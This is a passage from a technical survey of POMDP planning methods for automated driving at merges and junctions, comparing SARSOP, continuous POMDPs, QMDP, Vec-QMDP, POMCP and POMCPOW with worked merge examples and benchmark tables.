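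SARSOP also deletes sampled beliefs. Suppose that at some belief the upper bound for pulling out is −50 and the lower bound for waiting is 3. No optimal policy pulls out there, so the planner removes every sampled belief reached by pulling out. It then drops each alpha-vector that is no longer best near any remaining belief, even if it would be best somewhere else. In the merge example, the ego car has two decisions left only at p = 0.8, so the planner needs only one two-decision vector, (6.8, −11.9).

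Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, an improved version of HSVI, on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory. The table gives the time each needed to reach about the same reward:

| Task | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 6 s | Not within 2 hours |
| Grasping a block | 1,253 | 8 s | 60 s |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 s | 720 s |
| Following a person at home | 5,408 | 960 s | 2,880 s |
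| Rock sampling | 12,545 | 400 s | 250 s |
| Exploring with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 5,400 s | Not within 2 hours |

HSVI2 performed best on the rock sampling problem because its implementation can skip entries of the alpha-vectors, which helps most when the robot's position is fully observable. A driving planner can use the same property, since sensors measure positions well and the main uncertainty is about other road users' intentions.

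It needs some reduction of this kind because, on the grid used earlier, a merge with one other car and one hidden label has 4.5 million states, about 290 times as many as the largest problem in the table. A grid of 10 positions and 5 speeds per car would have only 5,000 states, but each cell on a 100-metre approach would be 10 metres long, and a car at 8 m/s takes 1.25 seconds to cross that distance. The planner could not distinguish between gaps that differ by one second, and a one-second difference often determines whether a merge is safe.

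### Mixed observability at a T-junction

With mixed observability, the planner stores a small set of alpha-vectors for each visible state, and each vector has entries only for the hidden variables. In the merge with one other car, a vector has two entries instead of 4.5 million. If each of the 2.25 million visible states needed three vectors, as in the merge example, the policy would hold 13.5 million numbers, or about 108 megabytes. The National University of Singapore's public SARSOP software (AdaCompNUS, *SARSOP*) uses this factored form. It reads a model file and writes a policy file.

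In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues assume a finite list of possible human intentions, build a motion model for each, and combine the models into one in which only the intention is hidden. In the driving application, the other road users are pedestrians, whose movement depends on where they want to go and on what the ego car does. SARSOP computes the policy offline.

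For several pedestrians, they suggest solving a separate problem for each and taking the most cautious recommended action. In *Human-Like Decision-Making for Automated Driving in Highways*, Sierra González, Garzón and colleagues (2019) object that this leaves out interactions between road users, so it does not carry over to highways, where each driver's behavior depends heavily on the others'. The objection also applies to merging into a line of cars, but it matters less at a T-junction when a single approaching car determines whether the ego car can go.

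Sezer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2015), in *Towards autonomous navigation of unsignalized intersections under uncertainty of human driver intent*, applied the method to that setting. They modeled how drivers behave at a T-junction and calculated the transition probabilities from that model. The ego car infers the other driver's intention while merging and acts on it.

The intention-aware planner had a lower probability of an accident than a time-to-merge approach and also got through the intersection faster. The time-to-merge approach judges a gap by the time the ego car needs to merge and the time left until the next car arrives. It treats two cars that are both five seconds away the same, even if one driver has begun to make room and the other has not. A planner that only shifted the balance between caution and speed would typically improve on one measure and do worse on the other,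 so the result suggests that inferring the intention was useful in itself.

Sezer and colleagues also tested the planner on a real automated car among human-driven cars. The method worked with real sensors and real drivers' reactions, but the test cannot confirm the reduction in accidents, because accidents are too rare to measure their rate with one car.

### A discretization learned during planning

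*Probabilistic decision-making under uncertainty for autonomous driving using continuous POMDPs* (Brechtel, Gindele and Dillmann, 2014) keeps positions and speeds continuous instead of dividing them into fixed cells. Brechtel's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Dynamic Decision-making in Continuous Partially Observable Domains* (2015), describes the method in full.

A continuous space has too many states to list a plan's value for each one, so the value is represented by an alpha-function, which gives a value for any position and speed. Monte Carlo value iteration estimates these functions by sampling. To back up a belief, the planner represents it with particles. For each action, it moves the particles one step forward with random variations, draws observations, and computes the beliefs that would follow. It picks the best existing alpha-function at each of those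 beliefs and averages their values. The action with the highest average starts a new plan.

The planner then needs a compact way to store the new plan's value in every state, so that it doesn't have to simulate the plan again each time it uses it. Brechtel's solver learns a decision tree that divides the state space into regions by a series of tests. It splits a region only when the states inside it turn out to have different values. The solver alternates between planning and learning, so it refines the division only where the plans found so far depend on it.

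Brechtel motivates the approach with an earlier highway planner that used fixed cells and had several thousand states. The cells were too coarse close behind a stopped car, where a small difference in distance decides whether the ego car can still brake, and needlessly fine once the ego car had passed and was driving away. The best division into cells also depends on the scene. If drivers accelerate less predictably, differences in distance matter even when the cars are farther apart.

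In a test resembling an intersection, a robot had to cross the path of a moving obstacle that it could see only within four metres. The state had eight dimensions, covering the positions and speeds of both. The solver took 543 seconds and produced 487 regions and 41 alpha-functions, whereas a fixed grid with four cells per dimension would have had 65,536 states. The robot slowed on approach so that it could stop where it could see the obstacle, then crossed or backed away to let the obstacle pass. On more realistic problems with 12 dimensions, the method needed fewer than 1,000 regions.

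The driving tests used real road layouts in Karlsruhe. Every 1.5 seconds, the ego car chose whether to hold its speed or to accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². This braking is so gentle that a car at 8 m/s would need 32 metres to stop, and Brechtel leaves emergency stops to a faster control layer. The planner received noisy positions and inferred speed and orientation from them. The reward was +5 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision.

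At one crossing, a building and parked cars hid traffic from the right, which had priority. The policy was to approach slowly and stop at a point with a good enough view. In one simulated run, the ego car waited nine seconds until it could see enough, let the other car pass, and then crossed. In another, it saw the other car after 4.5 seconds and never had to stop completely. Seeing an empty stretch of road also updated the belief by ruling out another car at those positions.

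Brechtel also solved the same crossing with a clear view. The ego car then had only two sensible outcomes, passing ahead of the other car or behind it, and the solver finished in less than 10 seconds. The blocked view took about five minutes because many more situations required different decisions. The policy for the clear view never included a full stop first, so using it at the blocked crossing would be dangerous.

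The method can also plan around the reactions of other drivers. In a simulated run, two lanes narrowed to one, and the ego car had to merge between two cars. The gap would have been too small if everyone had held their speed, but the ego car accelerated and merged into it because the planner's driver model includes interaction between cars. Whether such a maneuver succeeds depends on how well that model matches real drivers, which a simulation using the same assumptions cannot test.

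Brechtel's work also covers a right turn into moving traffic where a house and a parked truck block the view. The driver can see approaching cars only through the gap between them, so the driver must stop early, where the gap still gives a good view. A planner that always crept as far forward as possible would lose that view.

Sierra González and colleagues criticize the method for not explicitly representing uncertainty about other drivers' intentions. In the crossing tests, the other car could turn right or go straight, but the method put this uncertainty in its model of how cars move. A hidden route label, such as Hubmann's, would let the planner connect early braking with a later turn. PBVI's error bound also assumes a known, discrete set of states, so it does not cover errors from grouping continuous states into regions.

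### New junctions and other numbers of cars

A precomputed policy can apply to only a narrow range of situations, as the difference between the clear and the blocked view shows. The geometry of the junction is built into the transition model, the observation model and the reward. If a lane is wider or the speed limit is higher, the same distance to an approaching car leads to a different chance of collision. Brechtel's general models carry over to new places, but the solver has to compute a new policy for each situation, given the map, the goal and the initial belief.

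Computing a policy for the blocked crossing took five minutes, in which a car driving at 10 m/s covers three kilometres, so the car cannot wait until it sees the junction to start computing. A server could prepare policies in advance. At five minutes per policy, 500 junctions with three directions each would take 125 hours. But delivery vans and parked cars change what the ego car can see from one hour to the next. Covering ten arrangements of parked vehicles and one to five other cars multiplies the total by 50, to 6,250 hours, even if scenes with five cars take no longer than scenes with one.

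Each added car multiplies the number of states, so computing a policy takes longer. An alpha-vector computed for a scene with one other car has no entries for states that include a second, so each number of cars needs its own policy. If a cyclist appears and the model has no variable for one, the ego car cannot represent the correct belief.

The starting belief also matters, because point-based methods concentrate on the beliefs reachable from it. The vector (6.8, −11.9) is the right one for a merge that starts at p = 0.8. Where only 30% of drivers yield, it gives a value of −6.29, while waiting twice gives −2, so a solver that had kept only this vector would have no sound estimate there.

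Kurniawati and Patrikalakis write in *Point-Based Policy Transformation* that most POMDP planners recompute the solution from scratch when a change in the environment alters the model, which often wastes much computation. They propose adapting the existing policy instead. This could help when a lane closes or a speed limit changes, but it is less clear that much of the old policy would still be usable if two more cars arrived.

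Offline planning is still useful for a small problem that recurs in nearly the same form, such as a crosswalk with one pedestrian. A crossing with one other car also fits if both cars' positions are modeled as distances from the point where their paths meet. The same policy can then serve many junctions with similar lane widths and speed limits. The decomposition methods of Bouton et al. and Wray et al. depend on such policies.

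Looking up an action takes little computation. With 41 alpha-functions and a belief of 400 particles, as in Brechtel's eight-dimensional test, each decision takes 16,400 table lookups, and a mixed-observability policy with two hidden values needs only a few multiplications. HSVI and SARSOP also compute lower and upper bounds on the optimal value, which limit how far their policy can be from the optimum, so a small offline solution is a useful benchmark for faster planners. The upper bound tends to fall slowly because lowering it requires showing that all the other actions are no better, whereas finding one good action is enough to raise the lower bound.

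### What later planners replaced and kept

For complete traffic scenes, researchers largely moved to online planning. Sierra González and colleagues compare eight POMDP planners for driving, including their own. Only two, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' pedestrian planner and Brechtel and colleagues' continuous planner, compute the policy offline. Hubmann chose an online solver so that one planner could handle many road layouts. Bey, Tratz and colleagues write in *Tutorial on Sampling-based POMDP-planning for Automated Driving* that POMDPs had been restricted to overly simplified examples, especially when computing time was short, and that recent sampling-based solvers have eased this problem.

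*Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses an online solver, Adaptive Belief Tree, to plan for a car that has to cross without the right of way. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation* (2025) tests two other online solvers, POMCP and DESPOT, at simulated uncontrolled intersections and reports that they outperform deterministic approaches.

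*Decision Making under Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles in Urban Situations* (Chandiramani, 2017) also used Monte Carlo value iteration to choose the ego car's speed along a fixed path, with a separate network estimating what other drivers were doing. Like SARSOP, the planner limited its search to beliefs that an optimal policy might reach. It kept a good safety margin in all the simulated scenes, which included intersections, a zipper merge, a roundabout and blocked views.

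Online solvers narrow the set of reachable beliefs further by considering only those that can follow from the ego car's current belief. One such solver, DESPOT, keeps upper and lower bounds on a belief's value, as HSVI and SARSOP do, and uses the gap between them to decide where to search next.

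## Planning as if uncertainty ended after the next action

Point-based solvers store many alpha-vectors because the best plan depends on what the ego car will observe later. QMDP avoids this by choosing the next action as if the state would be fully known afterward. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced the method. It takes little compute, and one of the fastest current driving planners uses it, but it assigns no value to the information an action reveals about what another driver will do.

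### The formula and its cost

QMDP first solves the problem as if the state were visible. The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is then

Q_MDP(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · max over a′ of Q_MDP(s′, a′)

QMDP averages these values over the belief,

Q_QMDP(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest average. After acting, the ego car updates its belief by Bayes' rule as usual and averages again. The belief itself stays correct, and only the assumption about what the ego car will know later is wrong.

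In the merge example with two decisions, a car that knew the driver would yield could wait once and then go, for −1 + 10 = 9. If it knew the driver would not yield, it would wait twice, for −2. At p = 0.8, QMDP averages the two:

| First action | Driver yields | Driver does not yield | QMDP value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −100 | −12 | −12 |
| Wait | 9 | −2 | 6.8 | 3.06 |

The value of 6.8 would be correct if the ego car could tell for certain, after one observation, whether the other driver intends to yield. The true value is 3.06, because a driver may slow without intending to yield, or may not have slowed yet despite intending to.

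Each round of the calculation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, according to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014). The result is one alpha-vector per action, however long the horizon is. For a merge with one other car, the grid used earlier has 4.5 million states. If each action can lead from a state to ten others, a round with four actions takes 180 million operations, well under a second on an ordinary computer. QMDP removes the curse of history but not the curse of dimensionality. The four-car intersection still has 4 × 10¹³ states, so planners for larger scenes estimate Q_MDP by simulating from sampled states instead of computing it for every state.

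QMDP never underestimates the optimal value, because a car that is told the state can always ignore that information. Comparing the planners' options for the second action leads to the same result. An open-loop planner must pick one second action for all cases, a POMDP planner can pick one for each observation, and QMDP can pick one for each state. Under these three rules, the best plans in the merge are worth −2, 3.06 and 6.8. A still looser bound of 7.6 comes from assuming that the state is visible even before the first action, which *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls the MDP approximation.

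QMDP overestimates only the value of waiting, because going ends the episode and leaves nothing to learn. An overestimate that raised the value of every action equally would not change the choice, but this one makes QMDP wait whenever p is below 0.99, even though going immediately is the best choice above about 0.96.

The same mistake can make a car brake too late. At 10 m/s, it can stop before the junction by braking gently at 2 m/s² from 25 metres away, or hard at 4 m/s² from 12.5 metres. A planner that always assumes the other car's route will be known by the next step calculates little benefit from braking at 25 metres, even if the route will take two seconds to become clear.

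### An action that only gathers information

Suppose the ego car in the merge can also creep towards the gap. Creeping has a cost of 2 instead of 1 but provokes a clearer reaction from the other driver, who slows with probability 0.95 if they mean to yield and 0.02 if not.

When p = 0.8, the driver yields and slows with probability 0.76, and slows without meaning to yield with probability 0.004. Going when the driver slows adds 0.76 × 10 − 0.004 × 100 = 7.2 to the expected value. With probability 0.236 the driver does not slow and the ego car waits, which subtracts 0.236. Creeping is therefore worth −2 + 7.2 − 0.236, or about 4.96, and is the best first action.

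QMDP values creeping at −2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 5.8, one point less than waiting, so the ego car waits and gives up 1.9 points of expected reward. It would wait even if creeping revealed the driver's intention perfectly. QMDP assumes perfect information after either action, so the two values differ only because creeping has a lower immediate reward.

The loss grows when waiting reveals less about whether the other driver would yield. If that driver slows equally often either way when they see no merge attempt, the true value of waiting is −2. QMDP still assigns it 6.8 and selects it over creeping, so the loss rises to almost 7 points.

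A fully informed car would not creep in either state, so QMDP does not creep at any belief. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) calls such actions informative, meaning that they lead to observations but belong to no optimal policy for the visible problem. It proves that planners based on the visible problem are suboptimal if the value of the information from such an action exceeds the action's cost.

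With a long horizon, QMDP can wait forever. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely states. A correct guess gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives 0. The planner can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Guessing immediately is optimal, with an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.95 because it assumes that the state will be known at the next step and the guess will be correct. But the two states are still equally likely after waiting, so the planner waits again and never receives a reward. A car at a merge can freeze for the same reason if the other driver reacts only to a car that moves.

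Assuming that the state becomes known later reduces the error. The fast informed bound, which the solver SARSOP traditionally uses to initialize its upper bound, assumes that the planner learns each state one step late, so it must choose its next action from the observation alone. In the two-decision merge this gives the exact values, 3.06 for waiting and 4.96 for creeping, because no decisions remain when the state is revealed. With more decisions it gives only an upper bound. In the guessing example it gives waiting a value of 0.76, and a further step of delay, which Krale and colleagues introduce, lowers this to 0.61. Both values exceed 0.5, so a planner using either bound would still wait.

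QMDP does better where the action that makes progress also improves the view. At a corner where the view is blocked, QMDP may roll forward simply because this loses less time than standing still. In Brechtel's right turn between a house and a parked truck, the best view is farther back, but QMDP assigns no value to stopping there for the view.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that does something similar to creeping on a simulated on-ramp. The other driver is either cautious and opens a gap when the ego car comes near, or aggressive and closes it. The planner updates its belief within each simulated future, so an action that helps distinguish the two types is worth more because it improves later decisions. In one episode, the ego car accelerated after 0.8 seconds to provoke a reaction, the other car yielded,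 and the ego car merged ahead of it without braking. The simulated driver followed exactly the model that the planner assumed, which makes a reaction much easier to interpret than on a real road.

This ability requires a lot of computation. In a separate highway test with up to five surrounding cars in the model, the full optimization took roughly 0.4 to 3 seconds. Using a neural network to fix the easy decisions in advance cut this to 0.3 to 0.65 seconds in most cases. The planner needed a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so it did not run in real time.

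### QMDP in driving

An early driving application is *A Point-based MDP for Robust Single-Lane Autonomous Driving Behavior under Uncertainties* (Wei, Dolan and colleagues, 2011), which describes its method as an MDP extended to a QMDP framework. By that description, the method belongs with QMDP despite the paper's title, and not with point-based solvers such as PBVI, which account for future observations when planning.

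The planner controlled a car in a single lane and accounted for sensor noise, perception limits and the uncertain behavior of surrounding vehicles. In simulation, it adjusted how conservatively it drove based on the perception system's confidence. Road tests indicated that it helped the car avoid potentially unsafe situations and cope with occasional sensor failures. Averaging over the belief is enough to produce this caution. If there is a 20% chance that the car ahead is closer than it appears, the collision penalty in that case lowers the value of accelerating, whether or not the ego car could learn more.

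*Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty* (2018) combined QMDP with tree search. Its planner replaces a large random set of samples with a few weighted ones that preserve the belief's mean and covariance. In a test with limited sensor range, the planner's trade-off between average speed and worst jerk depended on how far the sensors could reach.

There is little direct evidence from intersections. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) compared QMDP with a rule-based planner and two online solvers, POMCP and DESPOT, on the same 60 simulated four-way intersections. About a third of these had added difficulties, such as drivers running stop signs. The rule-based planner avoided collisions in 61.7% of runs, QMDP and DESPOT each in 93.3%, and POMCP in 98.9%.

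Averaging over the belief was thus far better than following fixed rules, while QMDP and POMCP differed by about three intersections out of 60. Elsewhere, the paper also gives POMCP's rate as about 97.5%. The reported computing times are less consistent. The text gives 1 to 2 milliseconds per decision for QMDP and 30 to 50 for POMCP, but the table gives about 20 for every planner. The ego car could only stop, yield or go, so the test had no separate action for gathering information.

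### Hidden driver types on a freeway

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) measured more carefully what QMDP loses. The ego car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 metres, among up to ten other vehicles. All the cars' positions and speeds were exactly observable. The hidden variables were eight traits of each driver, such as desired speed, preferred time gap and politeness in changing lanes.

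The simulated drivers never crashed, so the researchers counted a run as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of several weightings of safety against success. All the planners used versions of the same tree search and differed in what they assumed about the hidden traits:

| Planner | Assumption about the traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
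| Normal drivers | Everyone has the same average traits | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe runs |
| Naive MDP | Traits change at random at every step | Safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Mean state | The average of the belief is the truth | Usually better than the two above, but overconfident |
| QMDP | Any traits in the belief are possible now, and known after one step | Better than mean state |
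| POMCPOW | The planner learns the traits gradually | Equal to QMDP or better |

Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. QMDP achieved much of this improvement. The mean-state planner did worse than QMDP because averaging can hide the risk. For example, if a driver may want a gap of either one or two seconds, the planner assumes 1.5 seconds, which is wrong in either case.

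POMCPOW did much better than QMDP when the drivers' traits were independent. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight traits, the mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW performed about equally well and nearly matched a planner that knew the traits. In that case, the planner can also infer from a driver's high speed that the driver keeps short gaps, so the uncertainty ends soon, as QMDP assumes.

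Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute QMDP's good results to the task, in which the car did not have to sacrifice anything to gather information. QMDP should also do well at a T-junction with a clear view, where the other car's movement reveals its route whatever the ego car does. It should do less well in a dense merge, where drivers reveal whether they will yield only if the ego car tries to move in, and at a junction with a blocked view, where the ego car must leave the quickest path to see best. The modeled freeway drivers also had fixed traits and no changing intentions, and the researchers name the realism of the driver models as the study's main weakness.

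This experiment used POMCPOW because some other tree searches can turn into QMDP without their designers intending it. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows how this happens. If measurements are continuous, no two simulations produce exactly the same one, so each observation branch contains a single sampled state. From there on, the search plans as if that state were known. The paper proves that a modified version of one such search converges to the QMDP values, so running it longer does not fix the problem. POMCPOW avoids this by keeping several weighted states in each branch.

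### Vec-QMDP

QMDP's assumption that uncertainty ends after the next action also makes it easy to run in parallel. In a belief tree, all scenarios that produce the same observation must share the next action, so the planner has to combine their results at every level. Under QMDP, the planner can choose different actions for each scenario after the first action, so it can search a separate tree for each one independently and then average their values.

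*Vec-QMDP*, published in February 2026, uses this to plan on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Jin and colleagues sample 64 scenarios, each with one predicted trajectory for every other road user, and estimate the value of each of the nine first macro-actions as

Q(b, a) ≈ (1/64) Σₖ [R(s, a) + γ Vₖ(s′ₖ)]

where Vₖ is the value of the best continuation if scenario k is the true one. The horizon is eight seconds, or four macro-actions.

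Eight processor cores each receive eight scenarios. Within a core, vector instructions apply one operation to eight numbers at a time, so the planner advances the ego car through all eight scenarios together. For collision checks, it instead uses the vector lanes to compare the ego car with several road users at once. Vector instructions work well only if the data lie side by side in memory, so the planner stores the trees as arrays instead of scattered objects. The search also favors branches of similar depth, because a scenario that finishes early leaves its lane idle. In very uneven scenes, this preference raised throughput by about 24%.

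A second stage refines the trajectory. It draws 64 new scenarios, with extra weight on dangerous intentions, and generates a trajectory for each. It then tests each trajectory only against the eight scenarios on the same processor core, which takes 512 tests instead of the 4,096 needed to test every trajectory against every scenario. The chosen trajectory has to do well on average over several futures, which partly offsets the search's optimistic assumption that the car will soon know which future it faces.

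Vec-QMDP built its trees 227 times as fast as the serial planner Hi-Drive in light traffic and 1,073 times as fast in dense traffic, measured in simulated branches per millisecond. Using eight cores instead of one accounts for a factor of about eight, and eight vector lanes for at most another eight. The rest must come from the memory layout and from simpler work per branch. For example, the other cars' trajectories are fixed in advance, and the planner can reuse collision-checking structures throughout the search.

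Planning time improved by a smaller factor, about 36, falling from 503 milliseconds to 14. The nuPlan scores are below. In the "replayed" tests, traffic repeats the recording instead of reacting to the ego car.

| Planner | Time | Regular, reactive | Regular, replayed | Hard, reactive | Hard, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive | 503 ms | 93.01 | 93.22 | 83.07 | 81.22 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 259 ms | 93.07 | 93.26 | 82.83 | 81.82 |
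| Vec-QMDP | 9 ms | 93.15 | 94.16 | 84.23 | 82.30 |
| Vec-QMDP | 14 ms | 93.22 | 94.36 | 84.23 | 82.84 |

HyP-DESPOT is a multi-threaded version of Hi-Drive. All three planners used 64 scenarios. Vec-QMDP scored highest in every column, beating the better of the other two by 0.15 to 1.2 points. Both the score and the size of the tree levelled off at about 14 milliseconds, so more time did not help.

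These times exclude the network that predicts the other trajectories. With it, the total was 65 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from prediction. The tests ran on a server processor. Jin and colleagues expect an automotive computer to be about 2.2 times slower, which would raise planning time to roughly 31 milliseconds.

The only safety comparison is between Vec-QMDP and HyP-DESPOT in replayed traffic. Vec-QMDP scored 99.36 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the regular scenes, against 98.74 for HyP-DESPOT, and 96.76 against 96.32 in the hard ones. The difference in the 272 hard scenes amounts to about one collision. Switching off the load balancing, which should not affect safety, changed the same score by half as much.

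Jin and colleagues take the safety results as a sign that QMDP is as safe as full POMDP planning. The benchmark is a weak test of this because it supplies processed positions and speeds, and in replayed traffic no driver responds to the ego car, so creeping forward cannot reveal whether a driver is willing to yield. Other cars never react in Vec-QMDP's own model either. In such a model, actions differ little in how much information they provide, so a planner loses little by ignoring those differences. The scores are also not broken down by maneuver, so they do not show how well the planner handles intersections or merges.

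### Paying the planner to reduce uncertainty

Jin and colleagues say the main limitation of their planner is its reliance on QMDP. They point out that the ego car still benefits from new observations each time it replans, and that a bonus for reducing uncertainty can partly restore the incentive to seek them. With such a bonus, Vec-QMDP scored 16.8 on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot has to find out which rocks are worth collecting, while DESPOT scored 13.4. Vec-QMDP took 4.2 milliseconds per plan, compared with 661 milliseconds for DESPOT.

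The result shows that the repair can work where gathering information is the main difficulty. The experiments did not include driving, where the size of the bonus would be hard to choose. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the merge at p = 0.8, waiting reduces entropy by 0.25 bits on average and creeping reduces it by 0.53. QMDP values creeping one point lower than waiting, so a bonus on the first decision has to exceed 3.6 points per bit to make the ego car creep.

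Such a bonus also makes the planner creep at p = 0.2, where creeping removes 0.56 bits and waiting removes 0.28. The best plan there is to wait twice, which is worth −2, while creeping is worth −2.49. The driver will probably not yield, and the chance of learning otherwise does not justify creeping. The planner makes this mistake because the bonus rewards every bit equally, whether or not it could change the decision. The mistake loses 0.49 points, much less than the 1.9 points the bonus recovers at p = 0.8, so the bonus may still be worth using. A belief tree needs no such bonus, because an observation's value there comes from the decisions that follow it.

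## Online tree search from the current belief

An online planner has only a fraction of a second to choose an action, but it can ignore most of the problem because it plans only for the ego car's current belief. It doesn't need a plan for a cyclist who is not there, or for a belief that could arise only at another junction.

Hubmann's planner also avoids adding state dimensions for details such as lane geometry, which it reads from the map as fixed parameters of the motion models.

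The curse of history remains even when the search starts from a single belief. With four actions and ten kinds of observation, the full tree for eight decisions has 6.6 × 10¹² histories, so online driving planners sample a few thousand of them. The error of an average over n simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends on how much the outcomes vary, not on the number of states. In the merge at p = 0.8, going at once gives a reward of either 10 or −100, with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 44. After 500 simulations, the typical error in the estimated mean is about 2 points, whether each state describes one car or ten.

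### POMCP step by step

Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP). It represents the belief by particles, which are sampled states, and grows a belief tree by repeating five steps:

1. Draw a particle at random from the current belief.
2. At each node already in the tree, choose an action by the upper-confidence formula below.
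3. Give the state and action to a simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it and estimate its value with a roll-out.
5. Back up the result: go back along the path and include the total reward from each point onwards in the average for the action taken there.

When time runs out, the ego car takes the action with the highest average at the root.

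The formula in the second step selects the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

Here Q(h, a) is the average result of action a after history h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and N(h, a) is the number of those that then took action a. The constant c scales the second term, a bonus for rarely tried actions. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the planner tries every action once before repeating any.

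Suppose that after 100 simulations of the merge, the planner has tried going 10 times, with an average return of −12, and waiting 90 times, with an average return of 2.5. With c = 20, going scores 1.6 and waiting 7.0, so the next simulation waits. With c = 50, going scores 21.9 and waiting 13.8, so the next simulation tries going again, since the first ten results may have been unlucky.

The tree search also updates the belief without applying Bayes' rule explicitly. Of 1,000 simulations that begin by waiting, about 800 start from a particle in which the driver will yield. The driver slows in about 640 of these and in about 20 of the other 200. The node for "waited, driver slowed" therefore receives about 660 particles, of which 97% contain a yielding driver, as in the exact calculation. The average value of going from that node is (640 × 10 − 20 × 100) / 660, or 6.67, which also matches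 the exact calculation.

POMCP needs only a simulator that produces samples, so designers do not have to write down the transition and observation probabilities. Silver and Veness ran hundreds of thousands of simulations per second and applied the method to a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

They also proved that, with a suitable c and a correct belief, the values converge to the optimum for any finite horizon, but convergence can be extremely slow. If a good action starts with a few bad results, the planner may neglect it for a very long time. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) point out in *DESPOT* that the upper-confidence rule can be too greedy, and that the worst-case running time grows like a tower of exponentials.

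Before convergence, the averages tend to be too pessimistic because they include simulations in which the planner tried a bad action later. In the merge, after the driver fails to slow, waiting again is worth −1 and going is worth about −48. If 5% of the simulations at that node try going, the node's average falls to about −3.4, although the ego car would never choose to go at that point. Bey and colleagues found that this averaging made their simulated car brake much earlier. They switched to a rule that uses the value of the best action at each later node.

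There is no standard value for c. Bouton and colleagues used 20 with a collision penalty of 2,000, while Hubmann used 20,000 with a penalty of 10,000. Bey and colleagues tested the effect of c on a car approaching a possible obstacle in fog at 30 m/s. When c was too small, the search sometimes missed the possibility of a crash, and the car did not slow down enough. When c was very large, the planner spread its 5,000 simulations so evenly that few went deep into the tree. The effective horizon became shorter than the time needed to stop, and at one such setting the car crashed in 43 of 50 runs.

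After the ego car acts and receives a real observation, the matching node becomes the new root, and its particles form the new belief. The planner discards the other branches, along with every particle that took a different action or produced a different observation. If 2,000 simulations were divided evenly among four actions and ten observations, only 50 particles would remain after one decision and about one after two. Planners therefore have to generate new particles, for example by adding small random changes to the remaining ones.

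### When no measurement occurs twice

POMCP works as described only if simulations can produce the same observation more than once, but real-valued measurements never repeat exactly. Each simulation therefore opens a new branch directly below its first action, and no later simulation enters that branch. The tree stays one decision deep however long the planner runs, and roll-outs estimate the value of everything after that decision.

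Progressive widening limits the number of branches. After N simulations have taken an action at a node, that action may have about

k · N^α

observation branches, where k and α are constants that the designers choose. While the number is below the limit, the planner simulates a new observation and adds a branch. Otherwise it sends the simulation down an existing branch.

With k = 4 and α = 0.2, the values Bouton and colleagues used, an action visited 500 times can have about 14 branches. Doubling the number of branches takes 32 times as many visits. Their planner ran 2,000 simulations per decision. If these divided evenly among four actions, each action would get 500, and each of its 14 branches about 36. One decision further down, each action would have about nine simulations and six branches, or one or two simulations per branch. The upper-confidence rule sends more simulations to the better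 actions, so the tree grows deeper there, but roll-outs still cover most of a 15-decision plan.

Widening restores the depth of the tree, but each branch still holds only the state that created it, so the search below the first decision becomes QMDP, as described earlier. The Bouton planner uses POMCP with plain widening, so it probably also assigns little value to gathering information.

The other fix is to treat observations as the same if they lie within a set distance of each other. In Hubmann's planner, an observation that is not close enough to any existing group becomes the center of a new one. Many particles can then share a branch, so the search still accounts for uncertainty within it. The groups depend on the order in which observations arrive, and they can overlap; Hubmann acknowledges that both effects can make the policy worse.

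A smaller distance threshold separates situations more finely but makes the search tree shallower. With a threshold of 10 metres, a car 30 metres away and one 45 metres away can belong to the same group. At 10 m/s they arrive after 3 and 4.5 seconds, but the planner has to choose one action for both. Bey and colleagues tested different thresholds with an obstacle at an unknown position. A one-metre threshold created so many groups that the tree became too shallow, and the car could not always brake in time. With large thresholds, a dangerous action could look good because the obstacle was farther away in many of the grouped cases. Some settings led to as many as seven crashes in 50 runs.

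### Weighted particles in POMCPOW

POMCPOW keeps progressive widening but represents the belief in each branch as a weighted set of states. When a simulation enters a branch for observation o, the planner adds the simulated state s′ to that branch with weight Z(s′, a, o), the probability density of observing o in s′ after action a. It then draws one of the branch's stored states in proportion to the weights and continues the simulation from that state.

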